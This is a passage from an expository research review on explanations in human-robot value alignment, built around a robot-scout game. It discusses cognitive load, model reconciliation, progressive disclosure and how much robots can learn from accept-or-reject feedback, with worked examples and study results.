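| Text summary | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.036) |

The published test statistics imply that people who read the summary were about half a standard deviation better at predicting what the robot would do than people who saw only the videos, but trusted the robot hardly any more. So a designer who relied on trust ratings would have rejected a useful explanation.

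The group that saw both the forces and the planned actions had the highest averages for trust and prediction, but neither was significantly higher than in the group that saw only the planned actions. The forces helped the robot, which performed best when it used both sources of information, but seeing them did little for people's trust. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that this level of detail may be too tedious to give people the impression that the robot is making sensible decisions.

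They also conclude that summaries are a poor way to build trust and that explanations should follow the robot's actions in real time. The experiment cannot show that timing matters, because the summary came later than the display of planned actions and was also less detailed. The summary's apparent disadvantage for prediction was only about 0.3 standard deviations, a difference that would usually go undetected with groups of 30.

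Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, arguing that people have more reason to trust a robot they can predict. This seems wrong, because a person can accurately predict that a robot is about to fail. Higher ratings were not necessarily more accurate either, since every group judged the same robot after one success and one failure. The explanations described how the robot carried out a fixed task, so the results are only indirect evidence about explaining a robot's values.

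Questionnaires can miss changes in people's trust in a robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found changes in trust when people had to supervise a robot while doing another task, but not in their survey answers. The explanation's effect on trust faded after several trials.

### Knowing the weights and knowing what follows from them

Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to test how well a person understands a robot without relying on her own opinion of her understanding. She can describe in her own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and assign them weights, choose the robot's preferred behaviour from several options, or demonstrate what the robot ought to do. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran an experiment to validate four such measures and found that they reflected two underlying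 components: how well the person's features and weights match the robot's, and how well the resulting behaviour matches.

A person can easily know most of a robot's values and still be wrong about what it will do. Suppose a commander knows the hurried scout's ranking except that she wrongly puts devices above time. She has five of the six pairs right, but when asked what the scout would do, she demonstrates the slow route. The demonstration measure takes the gap between the best route's score and her route's score, divides it by the gap between the best and worst scores, and subtracts the result from 1. If the fast route scores 1.10, the slow one 1.00 and the worst one 0.30, she gets 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875. Her mistake lowers her result only a little because the two routes are almost equally good under the scout's actual weights.

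The reverse can also happen. A commander who ranks the goals correctly but overestimates the weight the scout puts on time will expect it to refuse trades that it would accept. In the first section, a robot with the right ranking turned down a worthwhile detour for the same reason.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used both kinds of measure in the same experiments. In one task, people had to cross a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward. The explanation was a coloured map that grouped the squares into regions, and some maps reflected the true rewards much better than others. The researchers measured each map's distortion, the average squared error that remains when someone makes the best possible guess at each square's reward from the map. Participants then ranked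 features by importance and planned the best route they could.

In an analysis of 45 people, scores for ranking and route planning both fell as distortion rose. The correlations for ranking were −0.83 and −0.97 in two versions of the grid, compared with −0.68 and −0.63 for route planning. The link was probably weaker for planning because people had to work out a whole route as well as read the map.

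In a second task, which also had 45 people in the analysis, the reward depended on the colours of the samples that people collected along a route. Less distorted explanations were again associated with better rankings, but not with significantly better routes. Sanneman and colleagues point to the more complex visual display as a likely reason. If they had asked only for rankings, the explanations would have seemed to work in both tasks.

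The scores also need careful interpretation. Sanneman and colleagues divide the number of pairs that two rankings order in the same way by the number of distinct comparisons that appear in either. Someone who gets three of six pairs right therefore scores 3/9 = 0.33, but the same answers would give a Kendall's tau of 0. Researchers are also still developing measures for the robot's reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one to help practitioners check whether a reward function matches a person's preferences. It does not measure whether the person understands the robot.

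The sliders in the scout experiment measured only whether players knew the scouts' weights. Players who read the full explanation may have learned to report the weights without becoming better at predicting the next route.

A follow-up could separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its content by giving one group only the four current weights and another a longer account of each route's benefits and drawbacks. Players would then set the sliders and predict which of two unfamiliar routes a scout would choose. If the four weights led to better slider settings but the longer account led to better predictions, the benefit of the longer account would depend on what the player needed to know.

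## How much detail people can take in and use

Full explanations did not measurably help the scouts learn. Yuan and colleagues first suggest that this was because the game left players with too little attention to use the explanations. In every round, players had to follow the map, remember what the mission required and judge three routes. If the suggestion is right, the extra detail was useful but came at a bad time, and it might improve feedback in an easier game.

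### Limited attention and redundant detail

*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. A player with full explanations for three routes might see twelve gains and losses, four per route, as well as the changes in the scouts' weights. Reading these from a screen is easier than remembering them, but to use them she has to combine them with her own mission's weights.

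Detail can also get in the way when it repeats what someone already knows, which educational psychologists call the redundancy effect. Students may learn less from a diagram with a caption that repeats it than from the diagram alone, because they have to read both and check whether the two match. The full explanation in the scout game was partly redundant, since saving time could appear as a route's main benefit and again in the list of gains.

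If players ran out of attention, full explanations should produce better feedback than brief ones when the task is easier or players aren't pressed for time, for example in a game with one scout instead of three. If redundancy was the problem, cutting the repetition should help even in the original game. Redundancy alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because it should make full explanations worse than brief ones, and the scouts' average score was, if anything, higher with full explanations.

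Yuan and colleagues did not measure load, so they could not test either idea. Their other results count partly against the attention account. Players with full explanations spent ten minutes longer on the game, so they evidently had time to read. They also judged the scouts' weights better than players with brief explanations did, so they must have taken in at least some of the detail.

Players may still have been unable to use what the panel showed when they judged routes. Setting the sliders mainly requires recalling what the panel showed about the weights, but three times a round a player also has to judge a route by comparing its benefits and drawbacks with her own priorities. She could set the sliders well and have little attention left for judging routes. Measuring mental load directly, or giving some players a second task at the same time, would help show whether this happened.

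### Covering more of the system, or describing it more truthfully

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish an explanation's *completeness*, meaning how much of the system it covers, from its *soundness*, meaning how truthful each part is. If a robot scout correctly states a route's main benefit and nothing else, its explanation is sound but incomplete. The explanation would be unsound if the scout claimed to pick the fastest route when it really weighs four goals.

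Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and had 17 people with no background in computer science each listen to up to eight songs it recommended. For each participant, the system found 15 listeners with similar tastes, collected artists those listeners played, and chose songs with 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Participants could consult paper explanations, and after each song they told a researcher why they thought the system had recommended it.

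The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners and an overview of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no overview. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature. One group received explanations that were high on both measures, another received explanations that were medium on both, and the other two groups each received explanations that were high on one measure and low on the other.

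People whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores for understanding, while most people with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. People given sound but incomplete explanations also scored badly. On average, people with highly complete explanations made more correct references to features the system used (5.5, compared with 4.3 for everyone else) and fewer references to features it did not use (4.6, compared with 6.3).

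Each group had only four or five people, so a few unusually able participants could have produced this pattern, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. The scores count correct statements minus incorrect ones, so they may also favour people who had more material to repeat. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that the scout players who read full explanations chose better slider settings, and it is a reason to doubt that people can cope with only a sentence or two.

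Some additions helped more than others. Half of the participants who referred to the overview then described the recommendation process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. Most of the groups also saw how confident the system was in each recommendation, but only two people mentioned it, once each.

The study also gives some evidence that detail in one part of an explanation draws attention away from other parts. People who received the real decision trees looked at them repeatedly, and consulted the overview about half as often as people who received the one-feature rule (0.8 times against 1.4). They also expressed uncertainty, or asked for more information, about twice as often. Kulesza and colleagues therefore suggest that if people find full explanations too much effort, designers should simplify the individual parts but still cover all of them. For the scouts, that might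 mean showing all four goals but rounding the weights.

Simplifying explanations also has drawbacks. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from people who received the one-feature rule, and one of them could not understand why the system kept returning to loudness.

### The time it takes to use a longer explanation

Other researchers have found that longer explanations are harder to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules about the tastes and ailments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables in rainy weather. Participants then checked whether a recommended meal or medicine fitted the rules. They took longer when there were more rules or more new concepts, but repeating terms across rules made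 much less difference.

Lage and colleagues extended this work by also asking people to choose a recommendation from the rules and to decide whether a change in circumstances would affect the answer. They recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, food and medicine, but the effect of extra rules was significant in only one.

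People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when the rules defined a name for it and then used the name. This seems to conflict with Sanneman and Shah's finding that abstractions made rewards with many features easier to work with. But in the alien rules a name could be arbitrary, such as "windy" for an alien that was coughing or checking the news. Merging devices and exploration into "gathering information" is easier for a commander to follow, because she already knows what the phrase means.

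None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the extra load slowed people down rather than causing more mistakes. In their pilot studies, people who had to answer quickly or within a time limit were much less accurate. They also used practice questions to exclude people who were unable or unwilling to work through the rules, so the main results describe a fairly diligent group.

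If scout players behaved in the same way, the extra detail would mainly have slowed them down. This fits the longer rounds in the full-explanation group and makes it less likely that overload badly damaged their answers. However, people answering questions about an alien could always find the correct answer if they kept reading. A scout player could accept a route before reading everything and get no sign that she had answered too soon.

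These findings are compatible with those of Kulesza and colleagues, because "longer" means something different in each case. The music recommender worked the same way for everyone, so the extra pages in a more complete explanation disclosed more of it and could fill gaps in what people knew. The aliens with ten rules had more complicated tastes than the aliens with two, but both sets of rules contained everything needed for a correct answer, so the extra rules could only add work.

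How much detail helps people also depends on their task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to work with models that predict housing prices. Participants could anticipate a model's predictions best when it used few features and they could see how it combined them. Lage and colleagues include an early version of this result in the evidence they review. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tentatively attribute to information overload.

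Detail about how a model works can help people anticipate what it will do, but it can also distract them from the particular house, which they need to examine to catch a mistake. The scout players had similar tasks, since they used sliders to answer questions about the scouts and also judged proposals about particular routes. This supports a modest version of the attention account, in which detail about a robot's values improves people's knowledge of the robot but competes for the attention they need to judge its proposals.

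### The smallest explanation that justifies a plan

Research on automated planning gives a theoretical reason to keep explanations short. A plan puzzles someone when her model of the situation differs from the robot's in a way that makes the plan look like a poor choice. In *model reconciliation*, the robot estimates what she believes and searches for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan look best to her. It leaves out any other differences between their models because she doesn't need them to understand the plan.

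Suppose the hurried scout from the earlier examples proposes to go over a ridge instead of taking a more direct route. The commander knows its weights (0.40 for time, 0.30 for devices, 0.20 for exploration and 0.10 for resources). She believes that the direct route saves two units of time and that the ridge offers one more unit of devices. With those weights, she expects the direct route to score 0.50 higher (2 × 0.40 − 1 × 0.30). But the scout has discovered four things she does not know.

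| Discovery | Change in the direct route's lead |
|---|---|
| Mud cancels the time saving on the direct route | −0.80 |
| The ridge has another unit of devices | −0.30 |
| The ridge crosses one more unit of unexplored ground | −0.20 |
| The direct route passes four units of gold | +0.40 |

Taking everything into account, the ridge beats the direct route by 0.40. But the scout only has to mention the mud to justify the proposal, because the mud alone turns the direct route's lead of 0.50 into a deficit of 0.30. No other single discovery would be enough, and the devices and unexplored ground together would only produce a tie.

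An explanation this short will no longer be enough if the commander later hears about the gold, because the direct route will then seem better again, by 0.10. For the explanation to stay sufficient whatever she learns later, the scout has to mention the mud and either the extra devices or the unexplored ground, which is still only half of what it knows.

The argument for brevity is stronger when a person only needs to make sense of a plan than when she needs to know what the robot values. Suppose the commander instead has the mistaken view from the first section, that the scout weights resources at 0.40, time at 0.30, exploration at 0.20 and devices at 0.10. She will also expect the direct route to win by 0.50 (2 × 0.30 − 0.10). The mud takes away 0.60, which is more than that lead, so the one-sentence explanation satisfies her too, and she still believes that the scout is after gold.

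If the scout had told her all four facts, she would have expected it to take the direct route by a margin of 1.20. When it passed up four units of gold, she would have learned that she was wrong about its priorities. A fact can therefore be unnecessary for justifying a plan and still be the best evidence of what the robot values. Yuan and colleagues did not choose their brief explanations by this method, but the example shows how a brief explanation could be enough for judging routes and too little for learning the scouts' weights.

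Model reconciliation also depends on how well the robot estimates what the person believes, and one person may need a fact that another does not. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains conclusions, such as that a ship is fishing illegally, and can simplify its explanations by removing different types of causal information. They asked 123 online participants and five industry experts which versions they preferred. People generally liked the more complex explanations, but did not want low-level logical steps and gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background. The experts did not need background that some other participants found useful.

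Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, which may differ from understanding. They conclude that the types of information in an explanation matter more than its complexity, and the example of the gold is consistent with this.

### Weighing understanding against workload

Model reconciliation looks for an explanation that is just sufficient, whereas Sanneman, Tucker and Shah treat understanding as a matter of degree, with each improvement requiring some effort from the person. They produced the coloured maps described in the previous section with the *information bottleneck*, a mathematical method for finding the simplest summary that conveys a given amount. The method measures complexity by how many bits of information the summary preserves about the original, where one bit is enough to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their experiments linked more complex explanations to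 higher workload.

In the scout game, for example, there are 24 ways to rank the four goals, so the full ranking contains log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits if every order is equally likely. A player who learns only the top goal receives 2 bits. She can then order three of the six pairs correctly and will guess half of the other three correctly on average, which gives her an expected tau of 0.5. Learning which goal ranks second takes another 1.6 bits and raises her expected tau to 0.83. One more bit settles the last pair and brings tau to 1.

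The gain in tau per bit falls from 0.25 to 0.21 and then to 0.17. The best point to stop adding detail depends on how much effort the person can spare and how serious their remaining mistakes would be. A ranking of four goals is unlikely to overload anyone. If the full explanations overloaded the scout players, the routes' benefits and drawbacks are a more plausible reason than the weights.

Charts involve a similar trade-off between accuracy and mental load. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compares a sparse linear model, which uses few features and draws a straight line for each, with a generalised additive model, which can draw curves. The straight lines impose the lowest load but are the least accurate, while the curves are highly accurate but impose the highest load. The paper's own method, also called COGAM, is designed as a compromise between the two.

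People may find detailed explanations worth the extra effort. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summary or detailed explanations of the data used to train an AI system. The detailed explanations increased cognitive load, but people preferred them. They also led people to trust the system more, consider it fairer and feel they understood it better. A follow-up paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), reports that the load from detailed explanations was still moderate, averaging 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

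Anik and Bunt's study is good evidence that people will tolerate detailed explanations, but weaker evidence that they learn from them. Anik and Bunt asked participants to list the system's advantages and disadvantages, and tried to use the accuracy of these critiques as an objective measure of understanding. They now consider this measure limited, partly because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also saw that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others.

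### Letting people ask for more

One compromise is to begin with a brief explanation and let people request more, which designers call *progressive disclosure*. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) argues for using this approach in intelligent systems and compares it to conversation, where people usually explain themselves only when the situation calls for it. A scout could give a route's main benefit and show the trade-offs and weights only when someone presses a button.

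*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and that experts described existing explanation tools as overloading people with dozens of plots. The paper recommends putting the core information first and letting users expand it.

When explanations have several levels of detail, someone still has to decide which information is core. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices used three-level explanations of an AI system. Some found the most important information in the deepest level, and just knowing how much there was to read seemed to overwhelm participants. Several answered the study's questions by intuition rather than searching the explanations.

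Anik and Bunt tested both the amount of detail and progressive disclosure. Progressive disclosure improved people's sense that they were learning but did not effectively reduce their cognitive load. According to a project page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), progressive disclosure kept the load of detailed explanations close to that of summaries. The published abstract contradicts this and is the safer source. However, with 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in load.

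Giving people control over an explanation can add to their workload. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked 64 students to work out how an AI model classified cases with abstract features labelled A to E. The students saw counterfactual explanations, which show small changes to a case that would have led to a different result. They could all generate as many examples as they liked during a 30-minute session. The settings that determined which features were likely to change stayed fixed for one group and varied at random for a second, while a third group controlled them with sliders.

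| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but did not understand the model any better. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating. On average, they left a third of the features out of their searches, perhaps to make the task manageable. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the effort of operating the controls distracted them from the explanations.

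The study had only about 21 students per group, so it could reliably detect only differences in understanding of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Scores were fairly high in every group, partly because the model was simple, so there was limited room for improvement. Choosing which features a system may change is harder than pressing a button for more detail, so a simpler form of progressive disclosure might still improve understanding.

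Students with fixed settings felt they understood the model better than students with sliders did, although the two groups' objective scores were about the same. In Anik and Bunt's study, people's belief that a detailed explanation helped them may be similarly unreliable.

A commander will also ask for detail only if she realises she needs it. If she hears that the direct route is muddy, the scout's proposal makes sense to her, and she has no reason to open a panel that would correct her belief that the scout is after gold. Progressive disclosure suits people who know they are confused, but to correct people who are confidently wrong, the robot would have to notice the mistake from their feedback or show some of the detail unasked.

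## What a robot can learn from a yes or a no

Yuan and colleagues' second explanation for their null result is that players may have found the best reply without knowing much about the scouts, because three accept-or-reject answers allow only eight possible replies per round. Whether this is plausible depends on what the scouts do with an answer.

### From an answer to new weights

The scouts begin by predicting the answer. For each proposed route, they compare team plans that include the route with plans that leave it out, and calculate the difference d for each goal. They then combine the four differences using their current weights:

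D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

The predicted chance of acceptance is a logistic function of D, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

The number β sets how closely the scouts expect the player's answers to follow the score. If β is 0, she is equally likely to accept or reject any route. If β is very large, she almost never accepts a route that lowers the score. This is a standard way to model choices. Fisac and colleagues use an exponential model of the same kind for their simulated cook, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses one for several types of feedback.

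Once the player has answered, the scouts adjust each weight in the direction that would have made her answer more likely:

change in weight = η × β × (answer − predicted chance) × d

Here the answer is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The new weights may no longer sum to 1, so the scouts replace them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sums to 1.

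Suppose β is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and a scout starts with a weight of 0.25 on each goal. It proposes a route that gains 0.8 units of time, loses 0.4 of exploration and 0.2 of resources, and makes no difference to devices. D is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.525. If the player accepts, the scout multiplies each difference by 0.1 × 2 × 0.475 = 0.095 and adds the result to that goal's weight. The weights now sum to 1.019, so the scout subtracts just under 0.005 from each to bring the sum back to 1.

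| | Time | Exploration | Resources | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Difference the route makes | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Weights after an acceptance | 0.321 | 0.207 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
| Weights after a rejection | 0.171 | 0.297 | 0.276 | 0.255 |

The weight on devices changes slightly, even though the route has no effect on them, because the weights must add up to a fixed total. The more surprising the answer is, the more the weights change. If the scout had been 90 per cent sure of an acceptance, the same acceptance would have moved the weights only about a fifth as far.

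The calculation does not include the player's reasons. An acceptance moves the weight on time to 0.321 whether she studied the scout's weights and decided to correct them, read only that the route saves time, or pressed a button at random.

The rule also assumes that the player judged the route by the same differences the scout calculated. But a player without explanations sees a line on a map and has to guess what the route gains. One sentence of explanation helped a lot, perhaps because it told players part of what the rule assumes they know.

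### Answers as lessons

Yuan and colleagues add a second step, in which the scouts treat the player as a teacher. This step assumes that she can predict how each of the eight possible replies would change the scouts' weights, and that she tends to choose one that brings those weights close to the true ones. The assumed probability of a reply falls exponentially with the squared distance it would leave between the updated and true weights. The scouts then compare the reply they received with the other seven, and move their weights further towards values that, if true, would make it the most helpful reply.

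They cannot calculate this exactly because they do not know the true weights, so they use the weights from the first step instead. With a single proposal, it follows from the algebra that the second step always pushes the weights further in the same direction. In the example above, if the number that governs how carefully the player chooses her lessons is 10, a scout that expects her to be teaching moves the weight on time to about 0.45 after an acceptance, instead of 0.32.

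A teacher may give a different answer from someone who is only judging the route. The hurried scout from the first section, for example, puts too much weight on time. It proposes a route that gains one unit of time and 0.4 units of devices over the alternatives. The route is better by 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 under the commander's own weights, so she should accept it if she considers only the route. The table shows how each answer would change the scout's weights under the first step of the rule.

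| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Scout's current estimate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| After an acceptance | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| After a rejection | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Rejecting a good route teaches the scout more here, although the commander gives up the route. She can work this out only if she knows that the scout overvalues time, because accepting the route would teach it more if it undervalued time. The theory behind the second step therefore predicts that players who understand the scouts better will give better feedback, and that full explanations will help the scouts learn more than brief ones do.

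### Whether people answer as teachers

The second step comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. They proved that under certain conditions a learner that expects a helpful teacher makes at least as much progress as one that does not. Their theory requires the teacher to know the learner's state or receive a report on it every round. They then asked people to teach a learner which squares of a small map were good or bad by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The learner that expected teaching learned significantly more on every map. Expecting a teacher brought no benefit when the arrows were chosen at random, probably because the learner drew lessons from choices that were not meant to teach.

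In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a *literal* person, who simply pursues her goal, with one who acts to teach, and pair each with a robot that expects one or the other. They prove that a robot that expects teaching but gets a literal person never does better than a robot that expects a literal person but gets one who is teaching. If a designer is unsure how people will behave, it is therefore safer for the robot to take their actions literally.

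Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. In one condition, people were asked only to score points, and in the other they were told that someone else would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as well as the robot that expected teaching, even from people who were trying to teach, although in that case the difference was not significant. Only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, that mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot. The mixture explains only part of the first robot's poor performance with real people.

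The two studies may disagree because of what the teachers could see. Teachers in the 2021 study saw the learner's current view of the map and were told to pick the most helpful arrow, whereas teachers in the grid study never saw what their learner believed. Players who got full explanations in the scout game were more like the first group, so the second step should have suited them best.

Yet Yuan and colleagues detected no advantage for those players' scouts over the scouts in the brief-explanation group. This is modest evidence against the assumption that players used what they knew about the scouts to choose their lessons, though the experiment could have missed a benefit large enough to matter.

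The early rounds provide better evidence. A quarter of the way through the game, scouts in the explanation groups had already learned more than the other scouts, but the groups of players did not yet differ in how well they understood the scouts. The early gain therefore probably came from players judging the routes better. A difference in understanding may have gone unnoticed, though, because players had set the sliders only about twice by then.

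If players mostly judged the routes, the second step would exaggerate what their answers meant, particularly in the group without explanations. Scouts that used only the first step might have learned just as well, but the main paper does not compare them with scouts that used both.

### Models of what the person believes

Some researchers have started to include the person's beliefs in the model the robot uses to interpret feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system does and gives feedback based on what she believes about the rest. With an accurate model of how she forms those beliefs, the system can infer her values from her feedback, though some ambiguity remains except under certain conditions. A scout with such a model would infer that a commander accepted a route because she wrongly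 thought it passed a device.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models what a person thinks the robot believes about her preferences. The simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief and gives more weight to those that best fit its actions, whereas earlier work often assumed that she knew the belief directly. In two simulated tasks, the robot learned her preferences better with this method than with three alternatives.

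A person can understand what a robot believes about her preferences even when the robot is wrong about them. Li and colleagues varied how consistently a simulated human chose the best action. The most consistent version tracked the robot's belief better than a less consistent one, but taught the robot less about her true preferences. The researchers infer that highly rational people may take fewer actions that a robot can learn from. The result supports the distinction between understanding a robot and teaching it, but because the study tested no real people, it provides little evidence of how often people do one without the other.

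In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards by placing one card at a time. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. If the teacher seemed to overestimate its knowledge, it acknowledged what she was trying to teach and named an alternative it had not ruled out. Two comparison learners could only describe their own uncertainty, but they sometimes made two statements at once so that they gave about as much information as the first.

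Each of the 30 people in the analysis taught all three learners. After a two-statement message, they chose more informative cards for the learner that modelled their beliefs than for either of the others (p < 0.003 for both comparisons). They did not finish significantly faster with that learner, and many found the learners equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart.

These results weaken the claim that people never use what they know about a learner. But a teacher who can choose among many cards has more ways to act on that knowledge than a commander with two buttons.

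### How much eight replies can convey

Yuan and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer can limit learning because it gives a well-informed player no chance to do better than anyone else. This is easy to confuse with the explanation that the answer carries too little information, which does not fit the numbers.

Each round allows eight possible replies, so a reply carries at most three bits of information, and 16 rounds carry at most 48. Identifying one of the seven sets of weights in the experiment takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and even a full ranking of the four goals takes about 4.6. If players always answered correctly and the scouts asked good questions, a few rounds would be enough.

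Real answers carry far less information, because people misjudge routes and press the wrong button. The table assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be yes or no, and that each question is as informative as possible.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits per answer | Most that 48 answers could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 48 |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 | 25 |
| 75 per cent | 0.19 | 9 |
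| 60 per cent | 0.03 | 1.4 |

If only 60 per cent of a person's yes-or-no answers are correct, a whole game does not provide enough information to identify the mission. An explanation that raised accuracy to 75 per cent would multiply the information in each answer by more than six, which could be why a brief explanation helps so much.

How much a robot learns also depends on which questions it asks. Suppose that, in the first worked example, the player's mission gives one goal a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. With β still at 2, she would accept the route 73 per cent of the time if her main goal were time, 51 per cent if devices, 45 per cent if resources and 39 per cent if exploration. These chances are so similar that one answer provides only about 0.05 bits of information about which goal dominates. Forty-eight questions like this would provide at most 2.4 bits, and less if they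 covered the same trade-offs.

The scouts could therefore have learned more from the buttons than they did, although noisy answers waste much of that potential. Having only eight possible replies does not guarantee that the best one is easy to find. The commander with the hurried scout had only two possible replies to its proposal, but still needed to know the scout's weights to choose the reply that would teach it better.

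The argument works better if players were judging routes rather than teaching. A player who thinks a route is slightly worthwhile presses the same button as one who thinks it is excellent, so a more accurate judgment often produces the same answer. For a player whose mission puts 0.7 on time, the route in the first example gains 0.56 from time and loses 0.06 from its costs, so learning about the costs would not change her answer. Her answer would change if her mission put 0.45 on exploration, 0.25 on time, 0.20 on resources and 0.10 on devices, because the route would then gain 0.20 and lose 0.22.

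Coarse answers are therefore a plausible explanation for the null result. But this explanation depends on the missions as well as the buttons, and it would be weaker if players were trying to teach the robot.

### Proposing the best plan or the most informative one

The scouts could have learned more from each answer by asking better questions. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the system chooses its own questions, usually picking the one expected to yield the most information. For a scout, this would often mean proposing a route it isn't sure the player wants.

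Yuan and colleagues avoided such proposals both to keep the scouts looking reliable and because a scout's preferred plan can expose its mistakes. If all three proposals ignore suspicious devices on a mission where devices matter, the player can notice and correct the mistake.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a trade-off in how a robot chooses its questions. Informative questions speed up the robot's learning but may mislead the person about what it has learned, while revealing questions give the person a more accurate picture but slow the learning down. The robot can choose questions that balance both aims, and shift towards revealing ones as it becomes surer of the person's preferences.

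By that reasoning, the scouts had the least to gain from proposing their best plans at the start, when they gave every goal the same weight and their proposals revealed no priorities. Later, players with the full explanation could see in the panel how the weights had changed, so they didn't have to infer the scouts' priorities from the proposals alone. In that group, the scouts could have asked more informative questions, and players would still have seen what the scouts valued. Because the scouts proposed their best plans in every group, the experiment could not show this possible benefit of detailed explanations.

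Best-plan proposals can also mislead the scouts. Suppose a scout with equal weights finds a route that gains 0.4 units of time, 0.3 of exploration, 0.2 of resources and 0.1 of devices. Every player should accept it, whatever her mission, because it improves all four. But under the same settings as before, her acceptance moves the scout's weights to 0.261 for time, 0.254 for exploration, 0.246 for resources and 0.239 for devices, so the scout now ranks the goals in that order. Under the rule's assumption that people accept a route more reliably when they like it more, her answer is weak evidence that she favors time. If people accept any route that is good enough, her answer is not evidence of what she favors.

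The same process can entrench a mistake. A scout that overvalues time will tend to propose fast routes. If the player finds those routes acceptable, each acceptance makes the scout value time even more. A player who understood the scout could stop this by rejecting some acceptable routes, but a player who judged every route on its merits would keep reinforcing the mistake.

### Understanding that comes too late

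Players' understanding may also have improved too late to affect what the scouts learned. In a game of about 16 rounds, the scouts had done most of their learning by round 4, while players reached their best understanding around round 8 with full explanations and round 12 with brief ones. Yuan and colleagues do not suggest this explanation, which is an inference from their results.

Callaghan and colleagues had a similar problem in their card-sorting task. Their learner needed several turns to detect that a teacher was mistaken, so fewer informative cards remained when it made its corrections. A comparison learner made two statements at random times, which could be earlier. To remove this unfair advantage, the researchers ignored the comparison learner's data from the first two steps.

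Timing cannot be the whole explanation unless something stopped the scouts from learning later. They still had plenty to learn when their scores levelled off, and the published rule does not include a learning rate that shrinks over the game. Under that rule, an expected acceptance produces a small update, but an unexpected rejection produces a large one, so a well-informed player could still have corrected the scouts in round 12.

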